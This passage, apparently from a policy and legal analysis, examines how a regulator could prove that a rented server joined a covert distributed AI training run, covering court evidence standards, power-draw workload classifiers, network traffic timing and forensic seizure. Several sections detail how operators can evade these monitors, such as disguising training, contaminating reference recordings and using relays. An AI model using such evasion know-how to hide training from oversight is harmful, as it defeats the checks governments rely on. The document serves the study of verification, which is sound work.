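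According to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cobbler Nevada, LLC v. Gonzalez*, an appeals court held in 2018 that a subscriber's connection with an internet address is not enough for a reasonable inference that the subscriber is the infringer. The owner of a film called *The Cobbler* had traced one address to Thomas Gonzales, who ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the connection. The company sued him even though its own lawyer had concluded that he was probably not the person who downloaded the film. Its only evidence about him was his internet subscription and more than 400 unanswered notices about the downloading. The court held that the company needed "something more", and it refused to make subscribers liable for failing to police their connections.

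Later cases suggest what "something more" might be. *How Do You Know It Was Me?* describes a pair of rulings in which a judge in Illinois dismissed a complaint based on an address alone, then allowed an amended version with more details tying the subscriber to the downloads. Such details can include the subscriber's work and education, and other activity on the connection. Not every court agrees that they are necessary, and another judge in the same district declined to follow the *Cobbler* ruling. Most courts still let copyright owners use an address to obtain the subscriber's name, even though the address alone may not be enough to sustain a claim.

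The hypothetical unit raises the same problem in a milder form. If traffic records showed its address exchanging data with a known node, the inspector could trace the address to whoever pays for the broadband, but other tenants might share the line. Still, far fewer people can use a rack of H100s than can join a care home's wireless network. Once the inspector has established that the traffic came from the chips, the company was probably either using them itself or letting a customer use them. The traffic would not show which, and neither would prove that the company developed the model.

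AF Holdings also had to show that it could sue its 1,058 alleged infringers together, which the rules allowed only if their acts formed part of the same transaction or series of transactions. It argued that they did because everyone had joined the same swarm. But it had observed each user only at a single moment, and those moments were spread over nearly five months. Tatel was willing to assume that people in a swarm at the same time might be acting together, because they might be exchanging pieces of the file. People who downloaded it months apart had almost certainly never dealt with one another. He compared them to gamblers who play at the same blackjack table at different times.

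That comparison works for some AI activity but fails for a training run. Suppose a hundred firms download the same openly published model, and each fine-tunes it for its own customers. Like the blackjack players, the firms used the same starting material in the same way, and nothing one of them did affected the others. An inspector who found the same original checkpoint at two sites would learn very little about whether the sites were working together.

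In a DiLoCo run, each round begins with the parameters that the previous round produced. A node that trained in January and then left has therefore contributed to the model that another node continues to train in May, even though the two never exchanged anything directly. Contributors to INTELLECT-1 joined and left during the run. A regulator that counted only the sites it could show were active at the same time would miss much of the computing used to train the model. It needs to trace how each version of the model led to the next, and evidence of simultaneous activity is helpful but not essential for this.

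### When one state controls the evidence

Inspectors cannot enter a site in another country without permission. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), the International Court of Justice considered how far indirect evidence can make up for a lack of access. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and sailors died. Britain alleged that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. It also argued that Albania must have known about the minefield, whoever laid it.

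The International Court of Justice rejected the allegation about Yugoslavia. According to the Court's summary, a charge of "such exceptional gravity" against a state required more certainty than the evidence provided, and the origin of the mines remained a matter of conjecture. On Albania's knowledge, the Court found that the presence of mines in Albanian waters neither made Albania responsible nor shifted the burden of proof. But Albania's exclusive control of its territory might make it impossible for Britain to obtain direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence".

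Those inferences still had to meet a demanding test. Indirect evidence has special weight when it rests on "a series of facts, linked together and leading logically to a single conclusion" (quoted in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania*, 2016). Albania had intended to keep a close watch on its waters. It had protested against the passage of the British fleet but not against the laying of mines, and had not warned shipping. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions, the damage and the loss of life, according to a case summary from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

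Britain won by proving less than it had alleged. A government that suspected a hidden training run abroad might likewise find it easier to prove that the other state knew of the run and failed to report it than that the state had organised it. This would work only if the two states had agreed to report such runs. The inference of knowledge would also be weaker than in Albania's case, because Albania was watching a narrow stretch of sea and no government watches every rented unit with a broadband connection. A state is much more likely to know about a site if it supplied the chips or runs the building.

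The Court allowed Britain to rely more on inference because Albania controlled the place where direct evidence might have been. A domestic regulator that can obtain a search warrant is not in that position, and a court may ask why it did not use one.

An international agreement could reduce the need for such inferences by securing access in advance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. Some need little or no access from the suspected country, some need its approval, and others depend on rules about advanced hardware. Even generous access would leave gaps in the evidence. For example, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief includes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors on the connections between chips, which could record energy use and communication patterns but not what the chips were computing.

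In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that a building in Syria, which Israel had bombed in 2007, was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Syria said the building had been a non-nuclear military facility, and had cleared the site before inspectors arrived in 2008. The IAEA based its conclusion on satellite images, traces of uranium and other indirect evidence. Its Board of Governors then found Syria in breach of its obligations by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported the matter to the UN Security Council.

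The Syrian case shows that an international body can act on a finding that is less than certain, though half of the members who took part in the vote did not support the resolution. An AI regulator would struggle to reach "very likely" from the same kind of evidence, because few buildings other than reactors both look like one and contain traces of processed uranium, while many legitimate businesses have a room full of accelerators and an internet connection.

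### Where the comparison breaks down

Cartel law mainly concerns agreement, whereas under the European Commission's rule on averaged parameters, the computing used to produce those parameters counts whatever the hosts knew or intended. A company that rented its chips to a stranger may have contributed to a large run without sharing any plan. The company's knowledge becomes important later, when the regulator seeks a penalty.

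A regulator who reasons from cartel cases can therefore make two mistakes. The regulator may infer a joint run from similar machine behavior when the sites are only separate users of the same software. The agencies in E-TURAS were at least connected through a single system with one administrator, but anyone can copy an open-source training package and use it in complete isolation. The regulator may also overlook a real joint run because the hosts had never heard of one another.

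Some innocent explanations also involve a distributed run. The unit might be part of a run that stays below every legal threshold, or one that its developer has already reported. A regulator that had disproved the company's story about clients would still have to rule out both possibilities before alleging a breach, although its own files should show whether anyone had reported the run.

A suspect's alternative explanation can defeat the test only if it is plausible. In Anic's case, the court that first heard the evidence held that once the Commission had proved regular attendance at the meetings, Anic needed evidence, not just an assertion, that it had not gone along with the price plans. Anic complained that this reversed the burden of proof, but the Commission had to prove attendance first, and Anic was well placed to document its own pricing.

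The company in the rented unit should also be able to support its account, because a business that adapts models for clients should have contracts, invoices and the adapted models. If it produces them and they account for the chips' time, the inspector has little reason to continue. If it produces nothing, the inspector still has no proof of a distributed run, because having 16 chips does not by itself oblige the company to explain them. The missing records would count against it only if there were independent evidence that the chips had exchanged training updates with another site.

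## Showing that the node is training a model

Training draws electricity in a different pattern from running a finished model, so an inspector can gather evidence about what the chips are doing even if the company produces no records. The technique, called workload classification, is to infer from measurements whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. It can provide evidence of the first of the six facts, that the node did work that counts towards training. But it works only while the job is running, and an operator who expects inspectors can stop the job before they arrive.

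### Why training leaves a physical trace

Running a model requires a forward pass, which produces a prediction. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip computes how each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimiser update, which then changes the parameters.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) estimates that training uses about three times as much energy as running a model on the same number of tokens, because training requires more computation. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period or reduce it by training less, but can't train the model without it.

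High energy use alone doesn't identify training, because an inspector doesn't know how many tokens the chip has processed. A chip serving many customers may be as busy as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately difficult examples of non-training work on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per unit of data moved from memory. About a third fell within the range for training. Classifiers therefore also use changes in a chip's activity over time.

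According to Gargiulo and Kulp's *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), the optimiser update is the most recognisable part of that pattern. They expect the speed of the chip's memory to limit this phase, leaving the arithmetic units with less to do and briefly lowering power. When many chips train together, their combined power also rises and falls more slowly, about once a second, as they all compute and then exchange corrections.

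A node in a DiLoCo run should show the same signs, since it trains normally between exchanges. None of the studies described here tested a node in a real distributed run.

### How a classifier produces a label

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. The chips were training models in 867 runs and running them in 352. The other 185 covered work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They read nine counters built into each chip once a second, including those for power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They then divided the readings into 30-second windows and reduced each window to 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell.

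They then used these numbers to build a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions derived from examples with known labels. In the version meant for practical use, one forest classifies the work as AI or not, and another classifies the AI work as training or not. The result is a probability, so the user must choose how high it has to be for the chip to count as training.

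This classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.90 per cent of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of the others as training.

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power from outside the chip, using a probe clamped around the power cable of a single H200, a newer Nvidia accelerator than the H100. The probe took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their random forest classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models that were not in its training data.

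Every training recording in that test contained at least one complete optimiser update. A large job on slow hardware may go more than five seconds between updates. A five-second recording could then miss the clearest sign of training, so an inspector would need to record for longer.

### When the label is wrong

The 3.06 per cent false-positive rate is per 30-second window, not per machine. In the test, a new window began every 15 seconds, which would give 5,760 windows a day. At that rate, a chip that did no training would receive about 176 false training labels a day. If the errors were scattered at random, an inspector could discount them by looking for a pattern that lasted for hours. But if the classifier consistently misread one unusual kind of work, it could be wrong all day, and watching for longer would not help. The overall rate is not enough to tell which kind of error is more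 common.

Hardware matters less if the examples come from a variety of chips. When Rahman and Tajdari used examples from eight chip models to classify work on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent. When all the examples came from one consumer chip, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. They tested only Nvidia chips, so these results don't show how accurate the method would be on Google's or Huawei's.

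A change of workload can reduce a classifier's accuracy more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings from the same model of chip. One mistook every window in which the chip was reading prompts for a finished model for training. Reading prompts involves heavy arithmetic, as training does. The other made that mistake in only 2.4 per cent of the windows, but it missed the best-hidden training job completely.

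Kimpson's measuring equipment had different settings, and the model had 168 million parameters, compared with at least 4 billion in the original study. The retest therefore doesn't refute the 97 per cent figure, but it is a good reason not to assume that a classifier will be equally accurate in a rented unit.

An operator may also try to disguise training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. Once their classifier had examples of a disguise, it recognised that disguise every time. When someone who had studied the classifier designed new disguises, it recognised between 43 and 87 per cent of the training. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of four unfamiliar disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule that looked specifically for the optimiser update raised the 48 per cent figure to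 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent, which would be expensive in a long training run.

Training on several chips was harder to hide. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of it even when it was disguised in unfamiliar ways, partly because chips that train together exchange data in distinctive ways. They tested at most eight chips, all in one machine. The 16 chips in the invented case would probably occupy two machines, a setup they did not test.

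### Comparing the chips' work with a declaration

Kimpson also tested a method that needs no examples of training. The host declares every kind of work its chips do, and the inspector records the electric current each kind draws. A program then flags later activity whose current doesn't resemble those recordings.

In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the declared work was running a model and sitting idle. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

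The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which an inspector would soon notice. A more dangerous failure occurs if the host trains a model while the inspector is making the recordings. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold hid the hardest training job without causing extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. The inspector must therefore supervise the recordings and later test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

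An alarm means only that the work is undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared tasks that had nothing to do with AI, the program was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

This method suits a host that claims only to run models. It would be much less useful against the company in the rented unit, which says it adapts models, because training would be part of its declared work. When training made up 7 per cent of the recordings that defined normal activity, Kimpson's program stopped flagging full fine-tuning altogether.

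### What access the inspector needs

Software on the machine reads the built-in counters, so whoever controls the machine could report false values. A cloud provider monitoring a customer has an advantage over a regulator monitoring the owner of the chips, because the customer doesn't control the underlying system. Rahman and Tajdari say the regulator would need a tamper-resistant way to read the counters, a secure channel for the readings, and protection for the classifier.

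Comparing a chip's reported power with the power measured at the wall might expose some falsified readings. Rahman and Tajdari made this comparison on one desktop computer, using a smart plug. During ordinary work, each additional watt the chip reported corresponded to about 0.97 additional watts at the wall. Some disguises also made the computer's main processor work harder, which increased the plug's reading but did not appear in the chip's counters.

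A probe on the power cable avoids the need to trust the operator's software, but someone has to install it inside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would probably also need to be on site continuously. An inspector with a search warrant might manage this for a few hours, though the operator would know.

A meter on the electricity supply to the whole site would be less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks the once-a-second rhythm in power use when chips train together, even as the rhythm speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter must take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary billing meter would be too slow. All the data were simulated, and the simulated training job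 accounted for 90 per cent of the site's peak AI power. The program also responds to any other equipment whose power use has a similar cycle.

| Method | Tested on | Main result | What the inspector needs | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine Nvidia chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2 per cent of windows labelled correctly | The host's cooperation and untampered counters | The chip is probably training |
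| Probe and classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar models | Access to the inside of the machine | The chip is probably training |
| Probe and declared work (Kimpson) | One H200 | At least 99.9 per cent of training windows flagged | The same access, with supervised recordings of all declared work | The work is probably undeclared |
| Meter on the site's supply (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data | At least 96 per cent of undisguised training detected | A fast meter outside the operator's control | Something on the site has a cycle like that of training |

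This research is very new. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no published study had measured the false-positive rate of detecting training from power use. Such figures now exist, but only for a single chip or a simulated site. Ansari considered workload classification ready for use where the operator cooperates, but less accurate when a developer spreads training across several providers.

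### What a positive result leaves open

Rahman and Tajdari count fine-tuning as training, as do Gargiulo and Kulp, so a positive result in the rented unit would support the company's own account. The same result would count heavily against a host that claimed to be rendering video or only running models for customers.

How often a job repeats its cycle is unlikely to show whether it is fine-tuning or another kind of training. The simulation of a site's electricity supply assumed that fine-tuning jobs repeat their cycle 0.3 to 0.7 times a second and other training jobs 0.5 to 1.5 times. These ranges overlap, and they come from an earlier model of how AI uses power, not from measurements of the two kinds of job.

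The label also doesn't identify the model or its owner. Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their counters record nothing about a model's parameters or training text, because a provider can monitor its customers without seeing their secrets. Other physical measurements may reveal more. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that researchers have worked out a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions. But everyone who fine-tunes the same open model shares its design, so in that case the design would not identify the owner.

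The label also doesn't show how much training took place. In the same paper, Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared computation an operator could hide from an inspector who saw only a chip's power use. In the worst case, the operator of an Nvidia A100 could hide 1.16 times as much work as the chip could have done at its declared number format. This is possible because the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. If the inspector could rerun the declared work and impose other restrictions, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent of capacity.

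A negative result also doesn't show that a site's computing is excluded from the legal total. A site that only generates attempts at problems for reinforcement learning would correctly be labelled as running a model, but its computing may still count.

### Whether a court would accept the evidence

In a US federal court, the regulator would normally ask an expert to explain the measurements and the classifier. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires such testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable methods applied reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. A state judge hearing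 a case under SB 53 would apply the state's own rules of evidence but would have similar reasons to ask about testing and errors.

Workload classification has been tested reasonably well. Rahman and Tajdari invited other researchers to try to defeat their classifier, and Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings. Kimpson's retest is the kind of independent test a court would want, although its results favour the defence. Peer review has been more limited. Rahman and Tajdari presented their work at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference, and Kimpson's paper is a preprint.

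An opposing lawyer would question the published error rates closely. Rahman and Tajdari introduce their 98.2 per cent figure as a result for undisguised work, but they calculated it from 1,396 of their 1,404 runs, of which 421 were disguised. The lawyer would ask what the rate was for undisguised work alone. Small samples are another problem. Kimpson's monitor raised no false alarms during about 28 minutes of text generation on the test day, but that is too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour.

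The expert would probably have most difficulty showing that the method worked on these machines. A false-positive rate measured on one laboratory's H200 is a poor guide to the rate for 16 H100s doing a small company's work. The best answer would be to run known training and non-training jobs on the seized chips, with the same probe, and report how often the classifier was wrong. The expert should also have set the probability required to label a job as training before measuring the suspect work.

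With that preparation, a judge might well admit testimony that the chips' power use was characteristic of training. The same evidence would not support an opinion that the company had joined a distributed run, because none of the classifiers was designed or tested to detect one.

The regulator might instead offer the classifier's report without an expert. According to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), a party that offers such output usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. Proposed Rule 707 would require the output to meet Rule 702's reliability standards if it would count as expert opinion coming from a witness. The draft exempts simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. Raw readings from a power meter might qualify, but a classifier's conclusion that a chip was training almost certainly would not.

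The proposal has stalled. The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The department later argued that existing rules already covered machine-generated evidence (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). In June 2026, the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent the draft back for further study (National Law Review, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The delay matters little to a regulator that calls an expert, because Rule 702 already applies to the expert's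 testimony.

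## Linking the node to other sites through network traffic

A node in a distributed run has to exchange updates with the other sites, whereas a machine training a model alone has little reason to send anything out during training. The node's internet connection is therefore an obvious place to look for the rest of the run. Traffic can provide evidence of the second of the six facts, that other nodes did work for the same model.

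### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides the contents of a message, but anyone on the path between two computers can still record their internet addresses, how much data passes in each direction, and when. Network operators often keep this information as flow records, which summarise each connection.

The volume and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal information about its content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of AI programs on company computers, describes research in which observers of encrypted chatbot traffic inferred the topic of 53 per cent of the replies. Details of how a connection opens can also identify the software library used. But these methods need equipment on the network path and a classifier trained for each kind of program. They give only a probability, and they can't attribute the traffic to a particular user. Researchers developed them for chatbots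 and similar programs, so a classifier for training traffic would need examples from real distributed runs.

### How much a node sends, and how often

INTELLECT-1's nodes reduced each of the 10 billion numbers in an update to one byte, so a complete update was 10 gigabytes. The nodes formed a ring, and each passed pieces of the update to the next until all of them had the average. In a ring of n nodes, each one sends and receives

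2 × (n − 1)/n × 10 GB

which is 18.6 gigabytes for 14 nodes. Jaghouar and colleagues report that an exchange took a median of 469 seconds when the nodes were on three continents, and 103 seconds when all of them were in the United States.

Each Covenant-72B node sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced the update to about 2 gigabytes, 1/146 of its size with every number sent at 32 bits. Each node then downloaded the updates of up to 19 others. According to Lidin and colleagues, the nodes trained for a fixed 20 minutes and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so they were computing 94.5 per cent of the time.

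The sizes and daily totals below follow from these figures.

| One node's traffic | INTELLECT-1, 14 nodes worldwide | Covenant-72B, 20 contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Training between exchanges | About 38 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Length of an exchange | About 8 minutes | About 70 seconds |
| Exchanges per day | About 31 | About 68 |
| Sent per exchange | 18.6 GB | About 2 GB |
| Received per exchange | 18.6 GB | Up to about 37 GB |
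| Sent per day | About 580 GB | About 130 GB |

The 37-gigabyte download figure for Covenant-72B is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues assume connections of at most 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, the download would take ten minutes and even the 2-gigabyte upload would take more than two, so the published figures are not quite consistent.

These amounts are not extraordinary for a business that works with AI models. A 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is 20 gigabytes, so a company that backed one up every 38 minutes would upload slightly more each time than an INTELLECT-1 node did. Downloading a 72-billion-parameter model to fine-tune it takes 144 gigabytes. The direction of the traffic is more revealing, because a backup is nearly all upload and a software update is nearly all download. An INTELLECT-1 node sent and received equal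 amounts in the same few minutes, dozens of times a day.

Training text can't account for this traffic either. In one round of Covenant-72B, a node trained on about 12 million tokens. That much text takes up about 50 megabytes, roughly a fortieth of the size of the update the node then uploaded. If the chips in the rented unit were training and the line carried gigabytes in both directions around the clock, adapting models for clients would be a weak explanation for the traffic.

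The unit's broadband would also limit which runs it could join. Rahman gives the average American upload speed as 57 megabits a second. At that speed, an INTELLECT-1 exchange would take about 43 minutes, which is longer than the training between exchanges. A Covenant-72B upload would take less than five minutes.

Some distributed runs would not produce distinct bursts. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes methods that divide a model into fragments and exchange them at different times, which lowers the peak load on the network. In the newest version, a central synchroniser collects fragments from whichever nodes are ready and returns the merged fragments while training continues. An observer would see a steadier flow between each site and one central address. In reinforcement learning, the timing of traffic may be even less coordinated across sites, since *INTELLECT-2*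 (2025) describes it as "inherently more asynchronous".

### Why a hundred matching bursts may be one coincidence

Suppose traffic records show a burst every 46 minutes at both the rented unit and a site in another city, and a hundred bursts in a row began within a minute of each other. If both sites keep to a 46-minute interval, one match makes the others likely, so the hundred matches are not independent. Calculating the chance of coincidence as p¹⁰⁰, where p is the chance of one match, would give a figure that is effectively zero and too low.

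That calculation is wrong because the bursts are not independent. If two unrelated jobs have exactly the same period and start aligned, they stay aligned for as long as they run. Only the starting times have to coincide, and the chance that one job's bursts fall within a minute of the other's is 2/46, or 1 in 23. An agency that compared the unit with a thousand unrelated sites running jobs with the same period would expect more than 40 matches.

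Two separate jobs rarely have exactly the same period. If one job's cycle is a second longer than the other's, their bursts drift a minute apart after 60 cycles, or about two days. Training jobs also speed up and slow down, which Kimpson and colleagues allow for when they track a job's rhythm in a site's power supply. Bursts that stay aligned for weeks are therefore good evidence that the jobs are connected if the speed of the chips and the network sets the pace, as in INTELLECT-1, but much weaker evidence if a clock does, as with a scheduled backup.

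Shared interruptions are better evidence that sites belong to the same run. INTELLECT-1's nodes all waited for each exchange to finish, so one slow link delayed the next round everywhere. Some worldwide exchanges took up to twice the median time. Every few days a new node joined, and the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded a checkpoint. Once, 4 of the 12 nodes dropped out at the same time, and the organisers restarted the run from a checkpoint.

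If an unrelated site has a long pause about once every three days, at random times, the chance that one begins within five minutes of a given pause at the unit is about 1 in 430. The chance that three pauses in a row at the unit would all have a match by coincidence is about 1 in 80 million, compared with 1 in 23 for the hundred regular bursts. This calculation assumes that the two sites' pauses have no common cause. A fault at a cloud company that both sites use could interrupt unrelated jobs at the same moment.

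An investigator with the legal power to interfere with the connection could slow the unit's traffic at random times and check whether the other site's exchanges also ran late. This would rule out most shared causes of delay, because a fault elsewhere would not follow the random schedule. The test would work only if the sites wait for one another. In Decoupled DiLoCo they do not, so the test would fail and there would be few shared pauses to find.

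### The dispute over whether monitoring works

Researchers disagree about whether traffic can reveal a distributed run, largely because they assume different observers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider a developer who splits a run among accounts at large cloud companies. They assume that fewer than ten companies can support frontier training, and that these companies check customers' identities, record each job's computing and traffic, and share their findings with each other or a regulator. Such a company can observe both the chips and the connection. Seferis and Fist argue that even a thousandfold reduction in communication would leave detectable traffic, and that exchanges at regular intervals form a recognisable pattern. They accept that their method would fail if separate jobs could train with almost no communication.

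Covenant-72B supports Seferis and Fist's point about traffic volume. Its nodes exchanged updates only every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of 146, which together cut traffic by a factor of more than 4,000, yet each node still uploaded about 130 gigabytes a day. But Seferis and Fist designed their method to select customers for inspection, and they deliberately accept false alarms.

Kryś and colleagues agree that data volumes and addresses might expose a run divided among providers, but they think this will be difficult unless the providers share information. One provider may see a customer's chips exchanging data with a machine at a competitor, but only the competitor knows who rents that machine and what it is doing. Kryś and colleagues also think that operators could probably mask the pattern, and they considered work on customer checks and workload monitoring too slow. They disagree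 with Seferis and Fist mainly about how soon the necessary cooperation will exist.

Rahman rates the effectiveness of monitoring by internet providers as "very low" for both state and non-state operators. In Rahman's scenario, the developer owns its chips, so no cloud company can observe them, and spreads them over small sites with ordinary broadband. The internet provider carries encrypted traffic for a huge number of customers and doesn't know which of them have accelerators. According to Rahman, a run could pass 10²⁵ FLOP with less than 40 megabits a second of traffic per node, and an operator could make that traffic irregular or send it through relays. Rahman says more research is needed to determine whether any detection method is feasible. *Beyond Training* (2026), which mainly concerns the governance of finished models, goes further and calls the bandwidth profile of such nodes "indistinguishable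 from non-AI workloads".

That claim is too strong for the runs so far. Even a steady 40 megabits a second adds up to 432 gigabytes a day, which would be unusual for many small businesses, though not for one that stores security video elsewhere. Still, an internet provider could not tell from volume alone which of its heavy users were training models. Neither Rahman nor Seferis and Fist tested a detector on real traffic.

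The inspector in the invented case has an easier task than Rahman's internet provider, because the inspector already knows where one node might be. In this case, the provider has to look up only one customer's records, and the inspector can compare them with what the chips are doing. Rahman's low rating is a good reason not to rely on internet providers to find nodes, but it is weak evidence about how useful their records are once someone has found one.

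### When the other address is not a node

INTELLECT-1's nodes communicated through a virtual private network (VPN), which joins distant computers into one private network. Its supplier, Tailscale, routed some connections through its own infrastructure, so an observer at one node may sometimes have seen Tailscale's address instead of another node's. Even with direct connections, a node exchanged its updates only with its neighbours in the ring. The organisers' software rearranged the ring to avoid slow links, so an investigator might identify more members from several weeks of records than from one day's. Each node also sent a short signal every two seconds to a central store that tracked membership. The store's address could lead an investigator to the organiser.

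Each of Covenant-72B's nodes uploaded its update to storage at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the others downloaded it from there, so the nodes did not need to connect to one another. A node's internet provider would see traffic with Cloudflare, which many ordinary businesses also use. Cloudflare would be a better source of evidence about who uploaded and downloaded the files.

Comparing two sites' traffic might still connect them. All of Covenant-72B's nodes downloaded the same selection of updates, and the number selected changed from round to round. By the same arithmetic, a contributor would have received about 26 gigabytes in a round with 14 contributors and 37 gigabytes in a round with 20. If downloads at two sites rose and fell together for several days, a shared run would be a much better explanation than two backup schedules.

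Using a relay is not evidence of concealment. Jaghouar and colleagues needed a private network for their communication software, and Lidin and colleagues used shared storage partly so that the run's software could check each contribution before accepting it.

### Taps inside declared facilities

An operator who has agreed to monitoring can give inspectors much better evidence. A network tap copies the data that passes along a cable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes taps among six largely independent ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI work. The taps would intercept data passing between chips, and analysts would look for discrepancies with the operator's declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing hardware. But Baker and colleagues list verifying from the intercepted data that a cluster did only the declared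 work as an unsolved problem.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a tap on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Their device would compute a hash of the data, which is a short code that changes if the data change, and give the auditor only the hashes. The operator would keep the original data. The auditor could later choose hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a share p of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

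1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

so 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand.

If two facilities had such devices and divided their data into the same pieces, matching hashes might show that an update went from one to the other. The hashes would cover the contents of the traffic but not the connection details, so an auditor would need other records to trace an update to a site without a tap.

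Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the facility to ensure that all traffic passes through the device. They do not cover the search for undeclared sites, and Baker and colleagues focus on work that uses thousands of chips. An unreported unit with 16 H100s would have no tap, so these proposals would help its inspector only if a declared data centre were part of the same run.

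### How long the records last

An inspector who finds a node late in a run depends on records that others have kept. Retention periods differ between companies and countries, and Seferis and Fist do not specify one in their proposal. If an internet provider deleted its flow records after 30 days, an inspector who arrived on the last of INTELLECT-1's 42 days would have had no traffic evidence for the first 12. Rahman considers runs of up to two years, in which far more evidence could be lost. The regulator might then be able to prove participation for only part of the period, as in Anic's case.

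Large networks often record only a sample of the packets they carry. A sample is enough to estimate the size of an 18.6-gigabyte exchange, but it may miss short signals such as those INTELLECT-1's nodes sent every two seconds. A regulator that suspects a site should therefore ask the internet provider to preserve its existing records immediately. If the law allows, the regulator should also ask the provider to record the site's traffic in more detail before anyone enters the building, because the exchanges will end if the operator switches off the chips.

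## Searching the node and comparing what is stored on it

Traffic records can show that two sites exchanged data, but an investigator can usually read the data only on the machines. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that the operator of a discovered node could deny doing anything prohibited. A search can test that denial because a joint run leaves copies of the same model at several sites.

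The inspector needs legal authority to enter, and AI laws provide little of it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from a provider and evaluate its model, but its articles on general-purpose models don't mention entering premises. California's SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections of computing sites either. In the United States, an inspector without the occupier's consent usually needs a warrant to enter business premises, as the Supreme Court held for workplace-safety inspections in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A warrant for the rented unit should cover the machines' working memory as well as their disks, and should let the inspector keep the machines running long enough to copy both.

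### Before anyone switches the machines off

Cutting the power empties the working memory of a server and its accelerators. On a node in a DiLoCo run, this erases the list of connected machines, any training since the last checkpoint and often the copy of the parameters from the start of the round. It also erases the keys that unlock encrypted disks, so the disks may be unreadable without the owner's passphrase. An inspector should therefore copy the memory before the disks.

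Copying the memory of the unit's 16 H100s over a 10-gigabit link takes about 17 minutes. A running program would keep changing the contents during the copy, so a specialist would try to pause it without ending it. It may be simpler to let the program save its next checkpoint and copy that.

If the inspector leaves the network connection open, someone elsewhere may be able to erase the machines, but cutting it alerts the other sites, almost at once if the nodes signal as often as INTELLECT-1's did. The inspector needs to decide beforehand which risk is worse, and should record the open connections before cutting them.

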